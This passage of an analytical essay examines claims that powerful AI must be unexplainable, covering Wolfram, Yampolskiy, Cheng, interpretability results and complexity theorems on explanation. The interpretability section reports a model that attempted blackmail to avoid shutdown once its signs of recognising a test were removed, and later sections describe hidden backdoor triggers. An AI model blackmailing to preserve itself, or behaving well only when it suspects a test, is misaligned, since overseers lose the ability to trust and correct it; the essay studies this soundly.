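6. Such a restriction would therefore cost AI systems much of their power.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around. The builder fits them together as well as possible, and the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those were the stones available. Wolfram is fairly cautious about the last step, writing that it "seems unlikely" that machine learning would have had the same successes under such a restriction.

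Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. He uses what he calls rule arrays, which are cellular automata where one of two rules is chosen separately for each cell at each step. These choices correspond to a network's weights. The goal of one experiment was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. It used rule 146, which Israeli and Goldenfeld had coarse-grained, and rule 4, which makes a cell black only if it was black before and both its neighbours were white. A program changed the rule at one random place, ran the array from a single black cell, and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

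The program easily found arrays whose patterns end at the right time, and different runs found different ones. Most produce complicated patterns that just happen to end then, with no visible mechanism. But a person can design an array that anyone can understand. Using rule 4 everywhere else keeps the single black cell unchanged. At the step when the pattern should end, rule 146 at that cell's position turns it white, because both its neighbours are white. Wolfram points out that this solution exists, but that random changes normally don't find it.

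He also trained arrays whose cells combine two inputs using either "and", which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, or exclusive-or. These arrays learned to compute logical functions of three inputs, including a single step of rule 30. A person can build an array for rule 30 directly from its formula, p + q + r + qr, and see how it works, but that array is considerably larger than the trained ones.

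These experiments support the claim that training does not favour understandable solutions, but they give less support to the claim that understandable systems must be weaker. The designed array for the 50-step problem works perfectly, and the readable array for rule 30 gives the right answer for all eight possible inputs. Being readable made the second array larger but not less capable, though the extra size could be a serious drawback in a network with billions of weights. The training method also matters. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the change that helped most, training reached the required lifetime in a way he calls "mechanical". The same method got stuck when he tried to train an array to compute a numerical function.

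The experiments also do not show that the trained arrays are irreducible. Wolfram writes only that we can expect them to be. A complicated picture is weak evidence of irreducibility, because rule 90 produces one from a random starting row even though its later rows can be computed without running every step. A table with eight entries also fully describes what the array for rule 30 does, even if nobody can see how its parts combine to do it.

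The claim that an irreducible computation has no short account is also doubtful. Rule 30 has a very short description and no known shortcut. Cryptographers can explain the purpose of every part of a hash function, and they chose those parts to prevent shortcuts. Trained networks are harder to explain because nobody chose their parts for a reason, and they would still be harder to explain if every network had a shortcut.

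Wolfram himself says that machine learning usually fails when the task is irreducible. *Can AI Solve Science?* describes a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters that he trained on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's behaviour. The network had to continue the automaton's pattern from a piece 64 cells wide and 64 steps long. It was basically right where the pattern was simple, but usually only roughly right where the pattern was complicated. If networks do best on tasks with regularities, they may not need the irreducible computation that training happens to put inside them. Wolfram accepts that reducible ways of doing the same tasks could exist. His experiments show that training tends not to find them, but not whether an AI system restricted to them would be less powerful.

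### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram claims, however, that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, which are aspects of its behaviour that people can work out with limited effort. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he says there are infinitely many such pockets. His example from machine learning is the smooth curve that often appears when researchers plot how a large network's errors fall during training. He doubts that such regularities will reveal much about how a network processes information.

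A computation can have pockets of reducibility that do not help predict the part someone wants to know. In Rule 30, the diagonals near the right-hand edge have a shortcut, but it has not helped anyone predict the centre column. Pockets in a neural network would help an overseer only if they included the behaviour the overseer cares about, and Wolfram does not estimate how much they cover.

The loophole also makes his argument hard to test. If researchers explain part of a network, he can call that part a pocket of reducibility, and if they fail, he can blame irreducibility. That leaves only the claim that nobody will explain everything a powerful network does, which could be true even if researchers explain a great deal of it.

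### Yampolskiy, Ball and Cheng

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on irreducibility. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that nobody can give an explanation of certain AI decisions that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. He makes these claims about superintelligent systems in unrestricted settings, and accepts that a program for tic-tac-toe is easy to explain.

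Yampolskiy gives the example of a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and every weight is accurate but useless, while one that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but leaves out 98 others that contributed to the decision. He also makes a counting argument. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He treats the model and its data as such a string, and an explanation as a shorter version of it.

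The counting argument shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but not that this is true of any particular decision. An explanation of one decision doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. Suppose the network approves applicants who score above zero, a recent bankruptcy subtracts 50 points, and the other 99 facts together can add at most 40. "Refused because of the bankruptcy" is then a short and completely accurate explanation, since no change in the other facts would reverse the decision. For a borderline applicant there may be no such explanation, and computer scientists have proved theorems about how large an accurate explanation sometimes has to be.

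Yampolskiy bases his case for incomprehensibility on the idea that an ideal explanation proves a decision was correct. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. But other proofs may be too long for a person to check, a worry mathematicians already had about the proof of the four-colour theorem. He also suggests that understanding some concepts would require an IQ above 250, which no person has. This claim is hard to interpret because IQ scores only rank people against one another.

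Yampolskiy's argument is about explanations that are too long or too difficult, rather than Wolfram's computations that nobody can shorten, so it would apply even to a decision that a computer makes in a millisecond. But he agrees with Wolfram that a system limited to explainable decisions would sometimes have to pass over the best one.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, builds on Wolfram's essay but starts from economics. Friedrich Hayek described markets as emergent orders, which result from human action but not human design. Ball argues that neural networks are emergent orders too, because developers grow them instead of designing them, and that such orders are almost always inscrutable. He expects engineers to make AI systems fairly, perhaps very, predictable, but doubts that anyone will explain them perfectly. He concludes that regulations requiring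 perfect explainability are unlikely to age well.

This advice is sensible even if his theory is wrong, because regulators rarely need a perfect explanation. His own example of crystals is a problem for the theory. He counts them as emergent orders, but physicists can describe a crystal compactly as a small unit that repeats in every direction. The lack of a designer therefore doesn't rule out a compact description.

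Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the strongest claim, that a large language model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that human-readable rules cannot capture. He argues by contradiction. If people could fully explain a model, some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on all inputs. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system, a kind of program popular in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the model does, and Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are the ones they miss. Wolfram makes a weaker claim, that there is a tradeoff between power and explanation.

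The proof uses "expert system" to mean both the programs of the 1980s and any set of rules that describes a language model's behaviour on all inputs. The 1980s programs were weaker than today's language models, but they contained only the rules that people had managed to write. A set of rules that described all of a model's behaviour would, by definition, be as capable as the model. History shows that people didn't write such rules, and perhaps that they couldn't have, but not that the rules would be weak. As Yampolskiy notes, one can in principle turn any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

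Cheng also has a deeper reason for thinking that rules must fail, which is that language and logic are discrete and cannot capture continuous relationships. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story, whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the width of the gap between the bones, the wear on his blade and many other things that all affect one another. He thinks the relationships inside a network are continuous in the same way. But language models run on digital computers, which store every number with finitely many digits. Wolfram found that a small network still worked when he restricted its weights to discrete values. His rule arrays contain nothing continuous at all, and the trained ones are just as hard to read, so continuity can't be what makes these systems obscure.

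Cheng argues that a language model could not explain itself either, on the grounds that Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a system can prove, not whether it can describe itself. Programs can print their own complete text, and Gödel's proof relies on a formal system making statements about itself.

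### One output, all inputs and long runs

These writers mean different things by explaining an AI system. Yampolskiy's mortgage example concerns a single decision, Cheng's definition covers behaviour on all inputs, and an overseer may want to explain how an agent behaves over a long run in a changing environment. Irreducibility affects these three tasks very differently.

Irreducibility hardly matters for a single output, because one forward pass takes so little computation. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications, which suitable hardware finishes in a fraction of a second. The output is hard to explain because the intermediate numbers have no labels, and a shortcut would not label them.

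A model's behaviour over all inputs is hard to explain mainly because there are so many inputs. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of these, however quickly the model processes each one. To know that the model never gives a particular answer, a person needs a general fact about the network, like the fact that rule 110 never produces 01010. Researchers may fail to find such a fact even if each individual pass through the network has a shortcut.

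Irreducibility matters most for the agent's whole run of 10,000 passes, because the only way to learn how it will end may be to carry it out, along with everything the agent interacts with. Once the run is over, however, an overseer can use the record instead of a prediction. Explaining why the agent deleted a backup may require only a few of the 10,000 passes, if the overseer can tell which ones mattered.

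Wolfram's evidence comes from rule arrays rather than long runs of this kind. He describes rule arrays as the counterpart of networks in which data passes through each part only once, so they resemble a single forward pass, where the lack of a shortcut does the least harm.

### What researchers found inside language models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. They can test Wolfram's suggestion that the computations training finds merely happen to work, though their results cannot show whether a network is irreducible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

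At each token position, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, which every layer updates. The researchers wanted to translate the vector at a middle layer into words. They measured how a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final-layer vector at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

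Gurnee and colleagues use a method they call the Jacobian lens. It multiplies a middle-layer vector by the matrix J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the vector makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Each token corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors, and Gurnee and colleagues call the part of a vector that combines a few of these directions its J-space component.

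One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They did the same with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. The expected new answer became the model's top choice in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

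They also checked whether the lens had picked out a special part of the vector. For 90 such questions, they located the intermediate fact without using the lens and split its representation into a J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the change from spreading back into the J-space.

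Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an intermediate step, but had almost no effect on judging whether a text was positive or negative.

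Anthropic ran this study on its own models. *J-Space: Yet Another LLM Mind Reader?*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model but does not independently test the main results.

The spider example counts against the idea that a trained network has no mechanism a person would recognise. The model identifies the animal before reaching the number of legs, much as a person might, and the swap shows that this step affects the answer. For the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. These findings explain part of the computation but don't provide a shortcut, because someone has to run the model up to a middle layer before reading it. Using the lens in place of the remaining layers would also predict the next token poorly, because its top words in the middle layers usually differ from what the model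 writes next.

These results also count against Cheng's claim that the valuable and unexplainable capabilities are identical. Answering questions in several steps is valuable, and it depends heavily on the part of the vector that the lens can translate. The results are consistent with his weaker claim that nobody can write rules for a language model's behaviour on all inputs. They are also consistent with Yampolskiy's claim about 100% accurate explanations, since three in ten swaps failed even on the better models.

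An overseer can still learn something important from an incomplete explanation. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. An overseer who saw only the original runs would not have known that the model behaved well partly because of signs that the situation was a test.

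However, an overseer cannot rely on the lens to reveal every harmful plan. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space, as the continuation in Spanish did, and that the lens may miss a concept with no single-token name. Some of its word lists make no sense. Even a clear list doesn't show how its concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. Longer runs make the problem worse. Reading 25 layers at each of 10,000 tokens would give an overseer 250,000 lists, and someone would still have to work out which ones explain what the agent did.

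## Theorems on the size and cost of explanations

Informal arguments that capable AI must be unexplainable do not specify how long an explanation would have to be or how much work it would take to find one. Researchers have proved theorems about both. The theorems about length use Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, and those about finding an explanation use complexity classes such as P and NP.

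### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for a person to understand. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f.

According to the Complexity Gap Theorem, if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input. To prove this, suppose f and g gave the same output for every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

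This argument follows almost entirely from the definition of K, and it works even without the constant c. If a shorter program did everything a system does, the system would already count as that simple. The theorem therefore can't show that any particular system is complex. A network with a billion weights might only compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, in which case its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. No algorithm can calculate K for every function, so there is no general way to find out how much shorter a network's shortest description is than its list of weights.

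The theorem also allows the explanation to be wrong on a tiny fraction of inputs. Suppose an AI agent follows a short rule on all inputs except one string of 1,000 random bits, which makes it delete its user's files. A complete description has to specify that string, so it is about 1,000 bits longer than the rule. The rule alone is wrong on one input in 2^1000. Random inputs will almost certainly never trigger the exception, but an attacker who knows the string can, and in that case the rule omits the most important fact about the agent.

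Rao adds that the worst error of an explanation that is too simple is at least the smallest distance between a correct output and any other output. For a system that answers yes or no, this adds nothing to the fact that the explanation is wrong somewhere. For a system that can output any real number, the smallest distance is zero, so the bound is uninformative. The average error is also zero if the inputs on which f and g differ never occur in practice, although Rao claims it must be above zero.

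### How error grows as explanations shrink

Suppose that a coin toss decides a function's output for each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, so the function has no regularities to exploit. Rao's argument shows that, with very high probability, any explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the table, but this is false. An explanation can store 60% of the table and answer 0 for everything else. About half of those other answers are right, so the explanation is wrong on only about 20% of all inputs. A random function still has no short and accurate explanation, but developers train networks on data that do have regularities.

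Rao also considers systems that take d numbers between 0 and 1 as input and whose output changes by at most Ls when the input moves a distance s. One can explain such a system by dividing the input space into cubes, m along each side, and recording the output at the centre of each cube. No input is further than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cube, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). If L is 1 and the permitted error is 0.05, this method needs 15² = 225 cubes for a system with two inputs and 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for one with ten.

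This calculation gives a length that is always enough, but a much shorter explanation may exist. Rao's second theorem is meant to show that exponential growth is unavoidable. It states that an explanation of k bits has an error of at least about L/2^(k/d). That can't be true of every gradually changing function, because a system that always outputs 0.5 has a very short explanation with no error. The formula is also too weak to show exponential growth, since it requires only about 43 bits for ten inputs and an error of 0.05.

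A counting argument does show that, for some functions, the length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the input space is divided into cubes, nine along each side, a function can have either a small peak or a small dip in each cube, 1/18 high or deep at the centre. Any two of these functions differ by 1/9 at the centre of at least one cube, so no explanation can be within 0.05 of both. With ten inputs there are 9¹⁰ cubes and 2^(9¹⁰) such functions. There are too few short programs to explain them all, so most need an explanation of nearly 3.5 billion bits. But these functions are about as irregular as the limit on L allows, and nobody has shown that training produces functions like them.

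An explanation can be much shorter if it only has to cover inputs close to one case. Within a distance of δ/L from that case, the output changes by at most δ, so a single number predicts all the outputs to within δ. Rao claims that explanations of larger neighbourhoods are nearly as short. However, the program in the proof needs a separate value for each small region, and Rao does not count the bits that store those values.

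### The quadrilemma

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, avoid one weakness of Rao's theorem by relating an explanation's length to the task rather than to the system. They prove what they call a quadrilemma, four conditions that cannot all hold:

- the right outputs are complex, even for someone who knows the inputs;
- the AI performs well;
- people can understand the explanation;
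- the explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour.

An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. For an explanation to count as understandable, Suzuki and Wang require only that it be short, since nobody can understand a text that is too long to read. They don't try to define what people can understand. They estimate that a person reading nonstop would get through about four billion bits of English text a year. The weights of a model with one billion parameters take up 16 billion bits.

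Let y be the right output for input x, let Q(y | x) be the probability that the AI gives it, and let |e| be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the AI does on x. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. In bits, their inequality is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where c is a constant that may be negative.

The proof uses the explanation to compress y. Someone who has the explanation can compute the AI's probabilities and give likely outputs shorter codes, so that an output with probability Q needs about −log₂ Q bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest such program. The logarithm of |e| accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

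For example, suppose that no program shorter than 10,000 bits can produce the right answer to a question, and that the AI gives this answer with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Encoding the answer using the AI's probabilities takes 2,000 bits, so a faithful explanation of the AI needs roughly another 8,000. If the AI gave the right answer with lower probability, the code would be longer and the explanation could be shorter.

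But 8,000 bits is only about 1,100 characters of plain text, or roughly 200 words. A program can always produce y by printing it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of y. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation of the AI's behaviour on one input to be much longer than one output. If the AI's answers are short enough for people to read, this bound alone cannot show that a faithful explanation would be too long for them.

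The same argument gives a stronger result for an explanation that covers all inputs, because it applies to many questions at once. Suppose a model knows the telephone numbers of a million people, each with nine unrelated digits, and gives each correct number with probability 1/2. The numbers contain about 30 million bits, and the codes account for one million of them, one for each number. A completely faithful explanation therefore needs about 29 million bits, or four million characters. It must be this long only because it has to specify every digit, and most of it would be a copy of the directory. Yet an overseer could learn nearly everything worth knowing about the model's behavior from the sentence "it recalls the number that belongs to the name".

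Suzuki and Wang point out that the conflict would disappear if a short program could perform the task. C(y | x) would then be small, and the inequality would allow a short explanation. They suspect that no such program exists for tasks like writing text, because nobody achieved good results before large language models. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence, like Cheng's argument about expert systems, is about what people have managed to write. Nobody can test the hypothesis by calculating C(y | x) for real tasks.

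Complex outputs alone also do not guarantee that the explanation must be long. If a question has many equally good answers, C(y | x) is large for most of them, but each answer also has a low probability, so −log₂ Q is large too, and the inequality may allow a very short explanation. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the AI can predict outputs that have no short description. Suzuki and Wang prove that such a case exists, using a task whose only right answer is a fixed, incompressible string. They also construct tasks in which the exact relation between inputs and outputs is arbitrarily complex, yet an AI with a short and completely faithful explanation performs almost perfectly.

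Suzuki and Wang conclude that governance should assume explanations will be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. Rao similarly concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This advice is reasonable for rules that demand complete faithfulness. But Suzuki and Wang's theorem does not cover explanations that are faithful on 99% of inputs, or only on dangerous ones, which they leave to future work.

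They also leave out running time, so their result is distinct from irreducibility. The quadrilemma doesn't apply to an AI system that computes distant cells of rule 30, because the rule's table is a complete and very short explanation of the system's outputs, even though nobody knows a shortcut for computing them. The telephone model needs a very long explanation but answers at once.

### Three questions about one decision

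Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too much computation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of models by how hard it is to answer questions about their individual decisions. Every input and output of these models is either 1 or 0.

Consider a lender's system with three inputs: whether an applicant has a regular income (a), savings (b) and a guarantor (c). The system approves applicants who have an income and at least one of the other two. It therefore refuses someone who has none of the three. Barceló and colleagues study questions of the following kinds:

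- **Smallest change.** How few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision? This applicant needs two changes, an income and either savings or a guarantor.
- **Sufficient reason.** Which inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the others? Having no income is enough to guarantee refusal, so the smallest sufficient reason contains one input.
- **Count of completions.** If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? For people with an income there are four combinations of savings and guarantor, and three of them lead to approval.

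The lack of income fully explains the refusal, but getting an income would not be enough for approval. An applicant deciding what to do next needs to know which changes would lead to approval, while someone checking whether the lender followed its rules may need to know which facts were enough for refusal.

With three inputs, anyone can find these answers by listing all eight cases, but 100 inputs give about 10³⁰ cases, so the answers have to come from the model's structure. A free decision diagram makes this easy for some questions. It tests one input at a time, uses the result to choose the next input, and never tests the same input twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. The lender's diagram tests for income first and leads to refusal if there is none. It then tests for savings and leads to approval if there are some. Otherwise it tests for a guarantor and leads to approval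 if there is one and refusal if not.

To find the fewest changes that would get the applicant with nothing approved, one works up from the last question. At the guarantor question, approval takes one change. At the savings question it also takes one, to either savings or the guarantor. At the income question it takes two, one to income and one to either savings or the guarantor. Approved cases can be counted the same way. Half of the cases that reach the guarantor question are approved. Of those that reach the savings question, half are approved there and the other half go on to the guarantor question, where half are approved, so the total share is 3/4. Each question in the diagram needs only one such calculation, however many paths lead through it.

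One can also write the lender's rule as a perceptron, a model that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. It approves when 2a + b + c is at least 3. To find the smallest change, one changes the inputs in order of influence, starting with income, until the decision changes. Counting is harder because it requires finding how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. When the weights are large numbers, no fast exact method is known, although fast methods can give a close approximation.

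Barceló and colleagues obtained the following results for checking or finding such explanations.

| Question | Free decision diagram | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
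| Count completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, the class of problems for which one can quickly check a proposed solution. In coNP, one can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, such as a case in which a supposed sufficient reason fails. #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that may remain hard even with an instant method for solving every problem in NP. One is finding a smallest sufficient reason for a network's decision, because one has to search through many sets of inputs and, for each set, check that no combination of values for the remaining inputs changes the decision.

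### Where the difficulty comes from

Sufficient reasons are hard to check for neural networks because a network can compute any logical formula. If x and y are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(1 − x, 0) gives "not x", and one that computes max(x + y − 1, 0) gives "x and y". A programmer can therefore turn any formula into a network of about the same size. If that network outputs 0 for some input, it outputs 0 for every input exactly when no assignment of values makes the formula true. A fast method for checking sufficient reasons could test whether the output is always 0, so it could also solve the NP-complete problem of satisfiability, which is to decide whether a given formula can be made true.

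A similar construction makes the smallest change hard to find. Each input to a network represents a town on a road map, and is 1 if the town has a guard and 0 if it doesn't. The network outputs 1 exactly when every road has a guard on at least one end. If all the inputs start at 0, the smallest change that reverses the output places the fewest guards needed to cover every road. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

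Replacing a network with a decision diagram may not make it easy to explain, because the running times in the table grow with the size of the model, and the diagram may be exponentially larger than the network. A fast way to turn every network into an equivalent diagram of moderate size would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly. Decision trees can also be hard to explain, since finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's output is NP-complete.

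Barceló and colleagues also tried to show that deeper networks are harder to explain. They couldn't do this with the classes in the table, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. They used parameterized complexity instead, which treats the size of the network and the number of changes allowed separately. For a restricted type of network, and assuming that a certain series of complexity classes keeps growing, they proved that finding the smallest change is strictly easier with 6 layers than with 36, though it is still hard with 6.

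Worst-case theorems may also matter little for ordinary decisions. A formula built to be hard can be converted into a network that is hard to answer questions about, but training may never produce such a network. Programs that solve logical formulas routinely handle very large ones from chip design, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that computing time captures everything people mean by an interpretable model.

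### One decision or all decisions

A sufficient reason for one decision may not apply to another. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, therefore also studied global sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs that determine the output in every case. For the lender's system, such a set must include all three inputs, although having no income is enough to explain a single refusal.

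Every model has only one smallest global sufficient reason, which is the set of its relevant inputs. An input is relevant if changing it alone changes the output in at least one case. Every global sufficient reason must contain all the relevant inputs. The others can all be left out at once, because changing them one at a time never changes the output. A single decision, however, can have exponentially many sufficient reasons from which nothing can be removed.

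Bassan and colleagues proved that global explanations are harder to find than local ones for perceptrons, but that local explanations are harder to find for decision trees and neural networks, even though they cover fewer cases. They assume, as usual, that certain complexity classes differ.

The definition of a relevant input helps explain this. In a decision tree, an input's relevance can be tested by comparing pairs of paths that end in opposite decisions. If two such paths require different values for that input and for no other, changing it can reverse the decision. There are few enough pairs that the global question takes polynomial time. In a neural network, a single pair of cases is enough to prove that an input is relevant, whereas finding a smallest local reason requires the search through sets and combinations described above. For a perceptron, an input with a small weight may be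 relevant only if some of the other weights add up to almost exactly the threshold, and it can be very hard to find out whether they do.

For a language model, the smallest global sufficient reason would probably be too large to be useful, because nearly every token can affect the output in some context and would have to be included.

### Realistic inputs, ensembles and circuits

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every possible combination of inputs, including combinations that never occur. If the lender only accepts guarantors for people with an income, having a guarantor is by itself a sufficient reason for approval among real applicants. The original definition would also require the reason to include the income. Restricting explanations to realistic inputs can make them shorter.

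It can also make them harder to find. Suppose a neural network decides which applications are realistic, and a decision tree approves everyone with an income and rejects everyone else. To find out whether the tree approves all realistic applicants, we have to determine whether the network accepts any application without an income. Determining that is as hard as deciding whether a formula has a solution, even though the tree checks only income.

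Combining simple models can have the same effect. An ensemble is a group of models that vote on each decision. Suppose a logical formula has m conditions that must all hold, each involving only three inputs. A tiny decision tree can check each condition. If m − 1 further trees always vote no, the majority votes yes only when all m conditions hold. Deciding whether any input makes the ensemble output yes is then NP-complete, even though a person can understand each tree at a glance.

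If the number of trees is small and fixed, one can combine them into a single tree that follows the first, then the second, and so on. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give at most a billion leaves, and this number grows only polynomially with the size of the trees. By contrast, even three perceptrons can be hard to analyze. One can vote yes when a weighted sum is at least t, another when the same sum is at most t, and the third can always vote no. The majority then votes yes only if the sum is exactly t, and deciding whether any inputs produce that sum is NP-complete when the weights are large numbers.

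Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for a certain behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains. Finding the smallest circuit can be hard even for one input.

Suppose 50 neurons in the first layer of a network are active on some input, and each sends a signal to some of 200 neurons in the second layer. A second-layer neuron outputs 1 if it receives at least one signal and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs yes only if all 200 output 1. The smallest circuit that preserves the network's output must keep all 200 and the smallest set of first-layer neurons that together signal all of them. Finding that set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

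Checking a proposed circuit on that input takes only one forward pass. Researchers who don't need the smallest circuit can find one from which no single neuron can be removed. They switch off one neuron at a time, keep it off if the answer stays the same, and repeat until no more can be removed. For N neurons this takes at most about N² forward passes. The resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest one, and it may fail on other inputs. Verifying that a circuit agrees with the network on every input may require solving the same kind of problem as checking a sufficient reason.

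### When each test is a long run

These questions, like questions about a model's behaviour on all inputs, are hard because there are so many combinations to consider. A shortcut for each forward pass would not reduce the number of combinations.

The lack of a shortcut can add to this difficulty when each test is a long run. Suppose an AI agent works for an hour and deletes a customer's only backup, and the overseer wants to find the smallest change to its instructions that would have prevented this. If there are 100 possible changes, testing each one alone takes 100 runs, testing all pairs takes 4,950, and testing all groups of three takes 161,700. Doing all these runs one after another on one computer would take about 19 years. A shortcut that predicted each run in a second would reduce this to about two days, but the number of groups to test would still grow exponentially with the maximum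 group size. An overseer who can guess which few instructions mattered may need only a handful of runs, with or without a shortcut.

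## Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

An overseer who cannot predict what an AI system will do in a particular run may still want to know how often it will do something harmful. The usual method is sampling: running the system on randomly chosen inputs and counting the harmful results. Sampling requires no understanding of the system and works whether or not its computation can be shortcut. But every run requires the full computation, and rare harms take many runs to find.

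### How many runs it takes to see a rare event

If an event has probability p and a tester makes N independent runs, the share of runs where it occurs typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/N). Because this error shrinks as 1/√N, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs.

If an event has probability p in each run, the chance that it never occurs in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. A 95% chance of seeing the event at least once requires e^(−pN) to be 0.05, so N must be about 3/p. An event with a probability of one in a million needs about three million runs. Estimating its probability to within about 10% takes about 100 million runs. If each run is an hour of work by an AI agent, three million runs take 342 years of computing time, or about four months on a thousand machines.

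A tester who sees no harm in three million runs can be 95% confident only that the chance of harm per run is below about one in a million. At that rate, a system that handles 100 million requests a day could cause harm about 100 times a day.

These figures also assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests before then might never trigger the bad behaviour, which would become common once that year arrived.

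### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Jacob Hilton works, wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a system's structure can help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. Multiplying the three estimates is valid only because the conditions are independent. If the same inputs triggered all three, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

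ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate, computed from the weights, can always do at least as well as sampling at the same cost. Let M(c, x) be a network's output, where x is a random input and c is a context, such as the topic of a question. For every type of network there should be an estimator G, and for every set of weights an explanation π about as long as the weights or shorter, so that G meets three conditions for every tolerance ε:

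- it takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the output, so E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)];
- it is mechanistic.

Sampling with 1/ε² runs has exactly this average squared error. The contexts prevent cheating, since if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation of the network could simply contain the answer.

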